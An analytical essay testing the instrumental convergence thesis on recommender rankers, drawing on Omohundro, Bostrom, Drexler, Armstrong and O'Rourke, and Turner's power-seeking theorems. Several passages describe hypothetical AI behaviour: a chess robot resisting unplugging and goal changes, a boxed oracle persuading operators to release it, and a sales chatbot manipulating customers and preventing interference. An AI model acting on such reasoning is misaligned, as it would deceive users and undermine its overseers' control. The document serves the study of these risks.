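# Instrumental Convergence in Narrow Optimisers: Recommender Systems as a Test Case

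## Recommender systems and the instrumental convergence thesis

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a catalogue to show a user, and in what order. Social networks use recommender systems to fill news feeds, video services use them to choose the next clip, and online shops use them to pick products for the front page. Many recommender systems are rankers, which means they only output an ordering of existing items. Rankers don't write posts, send messages or run other programs.

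The instrumental convergence thesis, which comes from theoretical work on AI risk, holds that agents with very different goals are likely to seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and controlling their surroundings, because these help with so many goals. Its original proponents had powerful, general-purpose agents in mind. Rankers are a useful test because they combine heavy optimisation, sometimes over more than a billion users, with very little freedom in what they can do.

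### How a feed is made

A large platform holds too many items to examine each one closely while a user waits for a page to load. Engineers therefore chain several models in a cascade, starting with those that need the least compute. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a proposal for merging the stages, describes the usual arrangement, in which a retrieval model picks thousands of candidates from about a billion items, a pre-ranking model cuts them to hundreds, and a final ranking model orders them using richer information about each pairing of user and item. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, had six stages in early 2024, and *UniRec* (2026) gives the number of candidates at each as 8,000, 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and 6. In a conventional cascade, engineers design and train the stages independently, so "the recommender" is usually several models with several training objectives.

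A recommender system shows the user a slate, an ordered list of items that appear on the screen at one time. *TGR* (2026) writes the slate as O = (v₁, v₂, …, v_M), where the system chooses the M items based on the user's history and the circumstances of the request. The objective in that paper is a good response to the list as a whole, measured by watch time, time in the app or satisfaction.

Most of the work of ordering consists in predicting what a user will do. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a feed with 1.2 billion members. For each candidate post, the LinkedIn model estimates the probability that the member will linger on it past a set time, like it, comment on it or share it. A formula adds up these probabilities with weights, the system sorts the posts by the result, and business rules then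 adjust the list. X, the social network, works in a similar way. Its engineers released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the documentation that X (2026) updated in May lists fifteen predicted actions. They run from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. The score of a post is

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ),

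where the weight wᵢ is positive for actions such as a like and negative for actions such as a report. Further steps lower the scores of repeated authors, keep the highest-scoring posts and remove spam and violent material.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.0001 for the three actions, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. Post B, which is more provocative, has probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.002, so it scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.16 and ranks below A. If an engineer halves the penalty for a report, A scores 0.195 and B scores 0.26, so B ranks first.

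The cycle closes when the platform retrains the model on the responses to its own slates. LinkedIn trains its ranking models on impressions, which are showings of a post to a member, each labelled with what the member did. It keeps only a random tenth or so of the impressions that drew no click, and it updates the models every day with new interactions. The posts that a model ranked high yesterday therefore supply most of its training data today, since a post that nobody saw has no label. The newest LinkedIn model also takes past slates as input. It reads up to 1,000 of a member's recent impressions and the member's reactions to them, and Hertel and colleagues found that it still needed separate figures on each post's popularity.

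People also choose between finished models. The LinkedIn engineers compared their new ranker with the old one in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of members get different versions. With the new ranker, time spent rose by 2.10 per cent and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent, and it now serves most of the feed's traffic. The engineers had trained the model to predict accurately, but they kept it because members used the feed more.

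### Three ways to set up the problem

Engineers can pose the learning problem behind a feed in three ways, which differ in what the system gets credit for.

In supervised prediction, the model learns to predict responses that are already in the log. If y is 1 when the member liked the post and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability of a like, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For a post the member liked, the loss is about 0.22 for a prediction of 0.8 and about 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, but better predictions cannot change the responses, which came earlier. LinkedIn's ranker is trained this way, with one such loss for each type of action.

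A contextual bandit learns from the results of its own choices. In each round, it receives a context, such as the user's history and the time of day, chooses an item, and observes the reward for that item alone. Because it never observes how the user would have responded to the other items, it must sometimes show one whose reward is uncertain. It is designed to maximise the expected reward in each round, and the standard model assumes that its choices don't affect which contexts arrive later.

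Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the policy gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write it out for a media feed with five components:

- S is the set of states. A state summarises recent behaviour, for example a user's clicks on n categories of item over m stretches of time, such as the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
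- A is the set of actions. An action is the recommendation of one item or of a bundle of items, so for a ranker it is a slate.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the state becomes s′ after the system takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function, which turns engagement such as clicks or likes into a number.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts against present reward.

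At time t the system observes the state sₜ and shows a slate aₜ. The user responds, the state changes to sₜ₊₁ with the probability given by T, and the system receives a reward rₜ. The system is trained to find the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the sum continues for as long as the user keeps returning.

Suppose a video service can open a new user's feed with either a comic clip or the first episode of a serial. If it shows the clip, the user watches for 5 minutes now and, as a casual viewer, for 3 minutes on every later visit. If it shows the episode, the user watches for only 3 minutes now but starts following the serial and watches for 5 minutes on every later visit. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the current visit counts, so the clip is better by 5 minutes to 3. When γ = 0.9, the later visits have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so the clip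 is worth 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 minutes and the episode 3 + 9 × 5 = 48. The two choices tie at γ = 0.5. Only γ differs between these cases, while the user, the catalogue and the possible slates stay the same.

The state in such a model records a user's behaviour but leaves out much else about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system assigns them the same state, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's hidden interests, which affects the user's next response and which the system's recommendations may themselves affect. They also report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement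 learning in their recommenders. The LinkedIn ranker, by contrast, is a supervised predictor with a weighted sum on top, so it is not possible to tell from the word "recommender" alone which of the three problems a system learned to solve.

### The thesis

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the idea its first full statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system broadly, as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it, whatever its goal or architecture.

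His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) works through the consequences. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it can't win games while unplugged. It also has a reason to resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. It would also gain from more efficient search algorithms and from redesigning itself. All of these aims follow from its goal together with facts about the world, though none is part of the goal itself.

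Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects Omohundro's chess example outright, objecting that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. A program that searches over chess moves cannot discover that it should disable its operator, because disabling an operator is not a chess move. This is a strong objection for a program that only outputs moves, but Omohundro was describing a robot that has the same goal and chooses among actions in the physical world. A ranker resembles the chess program in that it only outputs rankings, but people see those rankings and react to them.

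Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its name and its most quoted wording. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is useful only as a means to it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that achieving any of several instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to realise its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He avoids calling these "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge, whereas most people file a tax return for good instrumental reasons without anyone saying that they have a drive to do so.

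Bostrom attaches conditions to the thesis that matter a great deal for narrow systems. His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. He expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably, so he concentrates on hypothetical superintelligent agents. Acquiring resources is worthwhile only for an agent that can get them easily enough and use them. Later work put the thesis into mathematics, starting with *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), but people who apply the thesis to feeds usually rely on the informal version.

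In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), a critic of the thesis, points out that Bostrom's sentence contains two claims joined by an inference. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek those means. The inference from the first to the second can fail. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He also mentions, but does not develop, a doubt about whether artificial agents are well described as having and optimising goals at all.

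The gap between what would serve a system's objective and what the system will do is just as wide for a ranker, though scruples have little to do with it. A video service might gain watch time if more of its users followed serials, but whether its ranker will come to favour first episodes for that reason depends on how the ranker learns.

### The argument applied to a ranker

Carried over to a feed, the reasoning needs four premises:

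1. The ranker optimises an objective, such as clicks or watch time.
2. Its slates affect things on which later reward depends, such as users' habits, tastes or continued use of the service.
3. Those later effects count in the ranker's training, or in the process by which people select one version of it over another.
4. The ranker is able to find slates that produce the effects, and to use them.

If all four premises hold, the ranker will tend to show some slates because of their effect on later reward, even though nobody asked it to. This requires neither desires nor awareness. An objective, effects on later reward and a training process that counts those effects would make influence over users useful to the ranker, which is Goal Realization. Adding the premise about ability extends the argument to Goal Pursuit. The dispute about feeds is over which of these premises hold for a ranker.

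Whether a ranker optimises for engagement depends on how much of the system is counted. LinkedIn's model is trained to predict accurately, and the push towards more engagement comes from the weighted sum, the sorting and the engineers who keep whichever version raises time spent. A sceptic can therefore describe the model alone as a forecaster, but the whole system, including the staff, optimises for engagement fairly hard.

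The premise that recommendations affect later reward is easy to accept in a weak form, because the slate of items a user sees today shapes the click history that the ranker uses tomorrow. A stronger form says that slates change what people want or believe, which requires evidence about people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has this stronger form in mind when he warns that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning may learn to alter its users' interests and beliefs.

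The three problem set-ups differ in whether their objectives include later effects. A reinforcement learner with γ close to 1 includes them by design, a contextual bandit's objective covers only the current round, and a supervised predictor's loss is calculated separately for each logged response. A/B tests complicate this distinction, because a test that runs for weeks can detect changes in users that the training objective leaves out.

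Bostrom's argument is only of limited help in judging whether a recommender is able to pursue instrumental goals, since he was writing about agents that reason about means and ends far better than any human. A ranker that scores a few hundred posts in a fraction of a second doesn't reason about means and ends. Training might still produce the same behaviour by trial and error, if a policy that happens to favour first episodes earns more reward over millions of users and is reinforced.

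## What a restricted action space does and does not restrict

The objection to Omohundro's chess example rests on the program's action space, the set of outputs it can choose between, which contains only chess moves. A ranker's action space looks just as harmless, since no ordering of posts switches off an alarm or moves money between accounts. But a "restricted" action space can mean any of three things:

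- Size: the system has few possible outputs. A light switch has two.
- Type: all the outputs are of one fixed kind, such as chess moves, temperatures or orderings.
- Causal reach: the outputs can change little in the world, whether directly or through the people who respond to them.

Restricting a system in one way doesn't necessarily restrict it in others. A button that launches a missile has a tiny action space but far-reaching effects, while a program that prints random numbers in an empty room has almost no effect on the world despite its endless possible outputs.

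### Counting slates

A ranker has an enormous number of possible outputs. If it fills k places from n candidates, it has n choices for the first place, n − 1 for the second and so on, which gives n!/(n − k)! ordered slates. For ten places and 1,000 candidates, that is

1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁹,

or nearly 10³⁰. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) uses the same count and points out that it grows exponentially with the length of the slate. Even at the end of a cascade like Kuaishou's, where ten clips compete for six places, there are 151,200 possible slates.

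The LinkedIn and X systems score each candidate and sort the scores, so 1,000 candidates need only 1,000 scores. Finding the slate with the greatest long-term value is harder, because the items on a slate compete for the user's choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) solves this problem exactly with linear programming, under an assumption about how users choose among the items, and also offers two faster approximations. Since no ranker compares all the possible slates one by one, the number of slates is a poor guide to how widely a ranker searches.

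A ranker can only output an ordering of items, but that ordering can influence what users do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (2015) models a system that proposes a slate of actions, only one of which takes effect. In a recommender, the user's choice puts that action into effect. Adding an item can even make a slate worse by drawing the user away from the best one. The ranker changes the odds of what a person will do next, and this can include actions outside the feed. If a feed puts a report about a failing bank at the top, some readers may take out their savings.

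### Five systems compared

Reach matters to the instrumental convergence thesis when an output's effects change the system's later reward or what it can do later. The five systems below differ in both respects.

| System | What its outputs can change | Whether the change comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature of a room and the fuel bill | Yes. Heating now alters the next temperature reading. |
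| Chess engine that trains against itself | The position on the board | Yes, but only within the game. |
| Ranker of spare parts in a warehouse | Which bin a mechanic opens first, and how long a repair takes | Hardly. The broken machine determines which part the mechanic needs. |
| News feed | What people read and, through them, what they do and publish | Yes, through clicks, return visits and new posts. |
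| Text-only adviser | Anything a reader does on its advice | It depends on what earns the adviser reward. |

A thermostat has only two outputs, on and off, but these affect the temperature it measures next. An ordinary thermostat follows a fixed rule, so nothing selects its outputs for their later effects. A learning thermostat that earned reward for comfort and lost some for the cost of electricity might learn to heat the house at four in the morning, when power is cheap, so that it needed less heating at seven. Heating at four would then be a means to later reward. Repeated decisions also turn a small set of actions into a large set of possible sequences. With one decision every quarter of an hour, a thermostat has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible schedules for a day, which is about a twelfth of the number of ten-item slates.

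A chess engine will give up a pawn for a better position later, and it usually protects its queen, because a queen is useful in almost any plan. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore describes chess engines quite well, as long as the "world" is the board. An engine that trains against itself on a simulated board is rewarded only for what happens on that board. If a website instead rewarded the engine for how many rematches subscribers requested, the engine could still only make chess moves, but it could earn more reward by sometimes losing narrowly.

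The warehouse ranker and the news feed could run the same code and choose among the same number of slates, but their lists differ in how they affect what happens next. A mechanic looks for a seal because a pump has failed, and the order of the list has no effect on which pump fails next. There is still a small feedback loop, since mechanics who always try the first bin will make it look popular in the log and may also empty it. In a news feed, the reader's next visit depends partly on this one, and publishers who see one kind of story do well may write more of it, which changes the catalogue.

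A feed differs from chess in how one action affects later ones, and this difference matters for formal definitions of power. A chess move changes which moves are legal afterwards, while a slate hardly changes which orderings the ranker can produce tomorrow but can change how much reward each ordering will earn.

### Narrowness as a safeguard

Some writers on advanced AI have proposed limiting very capable systems to narrow outputs or narrow tasks, to get useful work from them without the dangers of a general agent. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles, which only answer questions, and tools, which need not behave like agents at all. He contrasts them with genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises him as saying that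 a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle within its narrow field. Bostrom allows that an oracle might be either a tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering, so knowing that a system only gives answers doesn't settle whether it has goals.

The guide also quotes an early reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist, to the idea that an oracle would need no goals. He argues that a powerful oracle must plan how to acquire knowledge and improve itself, so it must already be optimising strongly before it answers anything. This argument has little force against a ranker that runs the same calculation on every request. The guide's more relevant point is that people usually imagine a tool being used by someone who is constantly making the decisions. A feed has much less supervision, because nobody asks it a question or checks a slate before it appears.

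Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for narrow tasks. Drexler argues that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each built for a task, rather than one general agent, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. His main example is machine translation. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence goes into the work. Better translation would require wide knowledge of history, sport and human motives, yet the system would still only turn one string of text into another. Drexler points out that Bostrom's thesis concerns agents whose final goals extend into the future. In a task with a limited scope and duration, pursuing long-term subgoals would waste resources, so further optimisation would tend to remove such behaviour.

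Drexler makes a good argument that a translator is safe because its task ends with the sentence. The type of output doesn't make it safe, since a text-only adviser also turns one string into another. Ranking can be equally limited if each slate is rewarded only for the immediate response to it. If the reward adds up over months of visits, the task extends beyond the slate, even though the output is the same.

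The usual objection to proposals for oracles is that a system can have a great deal of influence through the people who receive its output. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine a system in a perfect box that can affect the world only through its answers. They observe that it might still persuade or bribe its operators, or give advice whose consequences lead to its release. Because nobody knows how easily answers could manipulate people, they assume the worst and treat the system as arbitrarily intelligent. They also describe news aggregators as existing, very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces their users' views. The description fits this type of system well, but they give no evidence for the effect on users.

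Drexler accepts that oracles affect the world through their clients, and he thinks the danger lies in what developers optimise the advice for. Suppose an adviser can send one of two messages. The plain one recommends something worth 10 to the client, and 30 per cent of clients would follow it. The frightening one recommends something worth only 6, but 80 per cent would follow it. An adviser that maximises the expected result chooses the frightening message, since 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 is more than 0.3 × 10 = 3. An adviser that maximises the result given that the client follows the advice compares 10 with 6 and chooses the plain message, and it gains nothing by making clients more likely to comply.

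Feeds mostly rank items by something close to whether users will accept them. LinkedIn and X, for example, use weighted sums that mostly reward predicted responses. A ranker could instead order items by how much a user would value each one after choosing it, although someone would have to measure that value. Drexler doubts that competition will favour this more careful design. He argues that when developers judge their systems by demand, the most appealing advice may win even if it is harmful, and he lists comfortable filter bubbles among the products that AI already helps to build.

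Leaving the final choice to a person is only a limited safeguard. *Tools versus agents* points out that when a tool lists plans for people to choose from, their judgement depends on how well the tool summarises the plans. Someone choosing from a slate depends similarly on the ranker, which has already selected the ten options. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a tool-like design keeps the search for a good answer separate from the search for an effective way to present it. The warehouse ranker can do this because a seal's place in the list doesn't affect whether it fits the pump. The separation is harder in a feed ranked by expected response, because a post's place in the list affects the response that the ranker is predicting.

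### The ranker and the company

A feed also affects the people who run it. Suppose a new ranker increases evening viewing on a video service, and the staff respond by adding an autoplay button, sending more notifications and buying more servers. The ranker's slates prompted these decisions, but the ranker itself outputs only slates. If the decisions count as its actions, its action space includes everything a company can do, and the restriction to orderings disappears. The thesis then becomes easy to confirm, but the evidence shows only that companies seek money and equipment.

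We can divide the credit between the ranker and the staff by asking whether the ranker's slates would have been different if the staff had reacted differently. Suppose the ranker learns only from each day's clicks. It would have learned the same orderings from those clicks if the company had frozen its server budget, so buying the servers is something the company did. Suppose instead that the staff run twenty versions of the ranker for a month and keep the one with the most return visits. The engineers make that choice, but it determines which slates users see from then on, based on how earlier slates affected users over the month. In this case the ranker and the selection process together optimise for return visits, although the autoplay button is still the staff's own addition.

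Drexler calls the tendencies of a whole company or economy tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. He argues that the goals on Bostrom's list can arise from many local incentives without any agent planning to pursue them. For instance, AI systems typically acquire resources by providing services that people will pay for. He compares attributing a will to such a system with attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy, which may be useful but doesn't make the system an agent. He also concedes that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Tropisms explain how a platform can accumulate data and computing power even if the ranker behind its feed only predicts clicks, but they don't show that the ranker chooses any slate for that purpose.

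### From output to later reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for a safe oracle, one that restricts its answers and one that breaks the feedback loop. The first, a low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, such as yes and no. The short list isn't enough on its own, because a series of individually harmless answers could be dangerous together, so they also require that the oracle's reward depend only on its next answer.

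Their counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Occasionally, at random, the designers hide an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle gets reward only for these hidden answers. People read all the others and may act on them, but the consequences never affect the reward. In a small simulation, a neural network trained this way learned to predict the profits of fictional companies whose profits changed when a prediction became public. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because it had learned what would happen if nobody read them. A feed could not simply copy this design, since a slate that nobody sees gets no clicks.

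For a ranker, then, an argument that some X is useful as a means has to establish a chain:

slate → X → later reward → training or selection.

The argument fails if any link is missing, even for a ranker with 10³⁰ possible slates. With every link present, the ranker may still be unable to find the right slates. In the video example, the first two links hold for servers, since popular slates bring in revenue that pays for servers, and more computing power may improve later predictions and so raise later clicks. The last link is missing because a ranker that learns only from each day's clicks gives today's slates no credit for clicks that new servers make possible next year.

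## What the power-seeking theorems imply for a system that only ranks

Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals but gives no way of counting them. Several researchers have since proved theorems that count goals, and writers on AI risk often cite these as the mathematical case for the thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best-known ones for Markov decision processes, the formalism Kasirzadeh and Evans use to describe a media feed. We can therefore apply the theorems to a ranker, but the result depends on what we model as a state.

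### Power as average success

Money gives people power because it helps with many different goals, and a prisoner has little power because most goals are out of reach from a cell. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a number, which they call POWER. It measures how well an agent could do from a given state, on average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

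Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward any policy could collect starting from s. E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a chosen probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

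One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The agent need not want power or have any idea of it.

The result depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only for being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. For a more general result, Turner and colleagues look for patterns in the environment that hold whichever distribution they start from.

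### Why more options usually win

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room with two states, and the right door leads to a room with matching states plus one more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards within each pair of matching states makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but because of the extra state, some reward functions that favour right have no partner that favours left.

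Turner and colleagues make this exact using visit distributions, which give the discounted time a policy spends in each state. The right-hand door offers a copy of everything behind the left-hand door if swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available on the left into one available on the right. They prove that if this condition holds and no third route leads to either room, at least as many rearrangements of any given set of rewards favour right as favour left, whatever the discount factor. "Most reward functions" therefore means most rearrangements of the rewards, counting each once, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

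Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result with easier conditions for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more places to settle. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

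### A user with four states

Suppose that a ranker serves one user, who at any time is mainly interested in politics, sport or music, or has left the service for good. Suppose also, very generously, that the ranker can move a user who is still present to any of these four states with a single slate and keep the user there for any length of time. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

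The best policy from any of the three live states is to move the user at once to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If the rewards are 0.2 for politics, 0.5 for sport, 0.7 for music and 0.4 for departure, a ranker that starts with a politics reader should move the user to music. With γ = 0.9, V* is 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5. Subtracting the initial 0.2 and multiplying by 1/9 gives 0.7, the highest of the four rewards. The highest of four uniform draws is 4/5 on average, so POWER is 4/5 in every live state. After departure the ranker can only collect departure's reward, which averages 1/2.

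Letting the user leave is best only when departure has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of all draws. The table shows how rearranging the rewards produces this fraction.

| | Politics | Sport | Music | Departed | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Let the user go |
| Departed swapped with politics | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Keep the user on politics |
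| Departed swapped with sport | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Keep the user on sport |
| Departed swapped with music | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Keep the user on music |

Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Six of these arrangements make the user's departure best. Each of the six corresponds to three others that make keeping the user best, which accounts for the remaining 18.

No real ranker has this much control. Suppose instead that the user has a 10 per cent chance of leaving for good on every visit, whatever the ranker shows. With γ = 0.9, the user is then present for about 47 per cent of the discounted future, and POWER in a live state falls from 0.80 to 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.64. Letting the user go is still best for exactly a quarter of reward functions, because that fraction depends only on which policy is best, not on how much better it is. If slates had no effect on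 the user, POWER would be 1/2 everywhere and all policies would tie. The example therefore assumes that slates change users, which people dispute in the case of feeds.

### The same ranker, described by its log

With the same ranker, slates and user, we can instead define the state as the full log of slates shown so far, and let the ranker produce slates forever. If it fills six places from ten clips, every log has 151,200 possible next slates. No two logs merge, because each contains its whole history. The possible futures therefore form a tree that branches in the same way at every point.

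If each log has its own reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is the same at every point in the tree. Each slate is best under the same share of reward functions, because swapping the branches that follow slates A and B turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours B. The published theorems cover only finite sets of states, and an endless log has infinitely many states, but the same swap works. Nothing in this model is useful for most goals, so there is no instrumental convergence.

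The two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions because they count different goals. When the states are the user's interests, two different months of slates that both end with a devoted music fan earn the same reward. If the states are logs instead, a reward function can reward one exact sequence of slates and nothing else, and nearly all randomly drawn reward functions are arbitrary in this way. The log model still includes goals about the user, because in this example the log determines the user's state. If we counted only those goals, three quarters of them would again favour keeping the user. But they are such a tiny and unusually orderly part of all possible goals about logs that they barely affect the overall count.

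### The salesperson that can only write

Alex Turner, the POWER paper's lead author, debated this kind of case online with a commenter called Ofer. Ofer's example was a sales chatbot that can only output text and whose reward is the money the customer pays, possibly over a long period. Ofer thought a sufficiently capable system in this position would have reason to manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and prevent anyone from interfering.

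Turner denied that instrumental convergence applied to a chatbot that outputs one string of text after another. Events in the world never add or remove strings it can choose from, so it can steer towards different futures but can't gain or lose options. In his view, convergence comes from the structure of the choices, which here form a regular tree, and a complicated world full of other people doesn't produce it by itself.

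Ofer replied with the example of a system rewarded for maximising payments. Suppose some string would lead the customer to start a process that took over most of the world's computers and then registered enormous payments. An optimal policy would have to use that string or find something that pays at least as well. Turner answered that this is true of any string, and that a single reward function cannot show what most reward functions favour. Ofer had meant "most" in a different sense, and proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet a system that pursues them, which would give simple ones more weight.

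Ofer also argued against relying on the regular tree. Suppose we add a recorder to an environment where the thesis seems to apply, such as one with a robot that people can switch off. The recorder logs every choice the robot makes but affects nothing else. The states now include the full history, so they form a regular tree and POWER is equal everywhere. It would be strange if adding a recorder could make the robot indifferent to being switched off. Turner accepted the calculation, but pointed out that random goals in the enlarged model are mostly goals about the recording. The goals people give machines have more structure, so he still expected convergence in practice. He also objected that the recorder would have to keep logging the robot's choices after an explosion had destroyed the robot, which a real security camera would not do.

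Part of the disagreement between Ofer and Turner was a misunderstanding, for which Ofer took the blame. Ofer first suggested that the state might be the text exchanged so far, but later described it as the position of every atom in a world like ours. Turner has the better case on the theorem itself, and his argument fits rankers well. Whatever a ranker shows today, it can produce much the same orderings tomorrow, so POWER alone cannot establish that a ranker will try to influence anyone. Turner's argument assumes that the outputs never stop. He acknowledged that if people might shut down a chatbot for saying odd things, some branches of its tree end and the tree is no longer regular.

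Ofer makes the better argument about what to conclude for a particular machine. Someone who builds an automated salesperson wants it to make money. If manipulation makes the most money, the optimal policy is to manipulate, regardless of what would be optimal under other rewards.

### Most goals and one known goal

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and it is most useful when we don't know what an agent's goal will be. Engineers choose a ranker's objective and can write it down, so we can ask directly whether it rewards influence over users, without asking how many other objectives would.

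In the four-state example, suppose that the user watches for 12 minutes per visit when interested in politics, 8 for sport, 5 for music and none after leaving. A ranker that maximises watch time should keep the user on politics, regardless of how many possible reward functions favour that state. A recruitment site might have the opposite objective. If it earns a fee only when a user finds a job and stops visiting, departure has the highest reward, and the best policy is to help the user leave quickly. Only a quarter of random reward functions make departure best, but that fraction is irrelevant to the recruitment site because we know its reward.

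Counting objectives is still useful when the objective may change, since engineers at X or LinkedIn could alter the weights in their formulas. The count should then cover the objectives that a platform might plausibly adopt. Nearly all weighted sums of clicks, likes and replies give an absent user a score of zero, so keeping users usually raises the total. This reason does not depend on drawing objectives at random. An exception is possible under X's formula, which counts reports against a post, so a user who did little except report posts could score below an absent one.

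Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related criticism that he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about a system's designers, but we want to know what will happen given the choices real designers make. He argues that the theorems show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement. Turner and colleagues largely concede this. They present their count as a guide for someone with no prior information and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they add that doing so may be hard.

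### Objections to the counting

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad goes further, arguing that rearranged rewards tell us little even about how a system might have turned out. An agent acts on the values it has, and most rearrangements of them may never have been realistic possibilities. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would give him a robber's preferences, but he did not avoid those preferences by luck. The point applies more strongly to rankers, because an engineer who sets a weight wrongly might double the value of a reply, but is unlikely to credit closed accounts with a politics fan's watch time.

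Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how finely the model divides the world. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state, which makes it a poor choice under most reward functions. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents really would go, which would give the danger an easy remedy, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike. But if dividing a state into many doesn't change an agent's behaviour, we can infer little from shutdown being a single state about whether the agent will avoid it.

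We can do the same to the four-state example. Suppose that a departing user goes to one of seven rival services, that the ranker can choose which one, and that each has its own random reward. Seven of the ten states are now departures, so letting the user go is best for 70 per cent of reward functions. But POWER is highest while the user is present. It has risen to 10/11 in a live state, because the ranker can reach all ten states from there, and is still 1/2 after any departure. Most reward functions therefore favour leaving the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues recognise that seeking POWER can be a detour in some environments, because POWER is an average over rewards while "most" is a count of them. Nobody modelling an ordinary feed would divide departures by destination, since the platform earns nothing from any of them, but we know that only because we know the objective.

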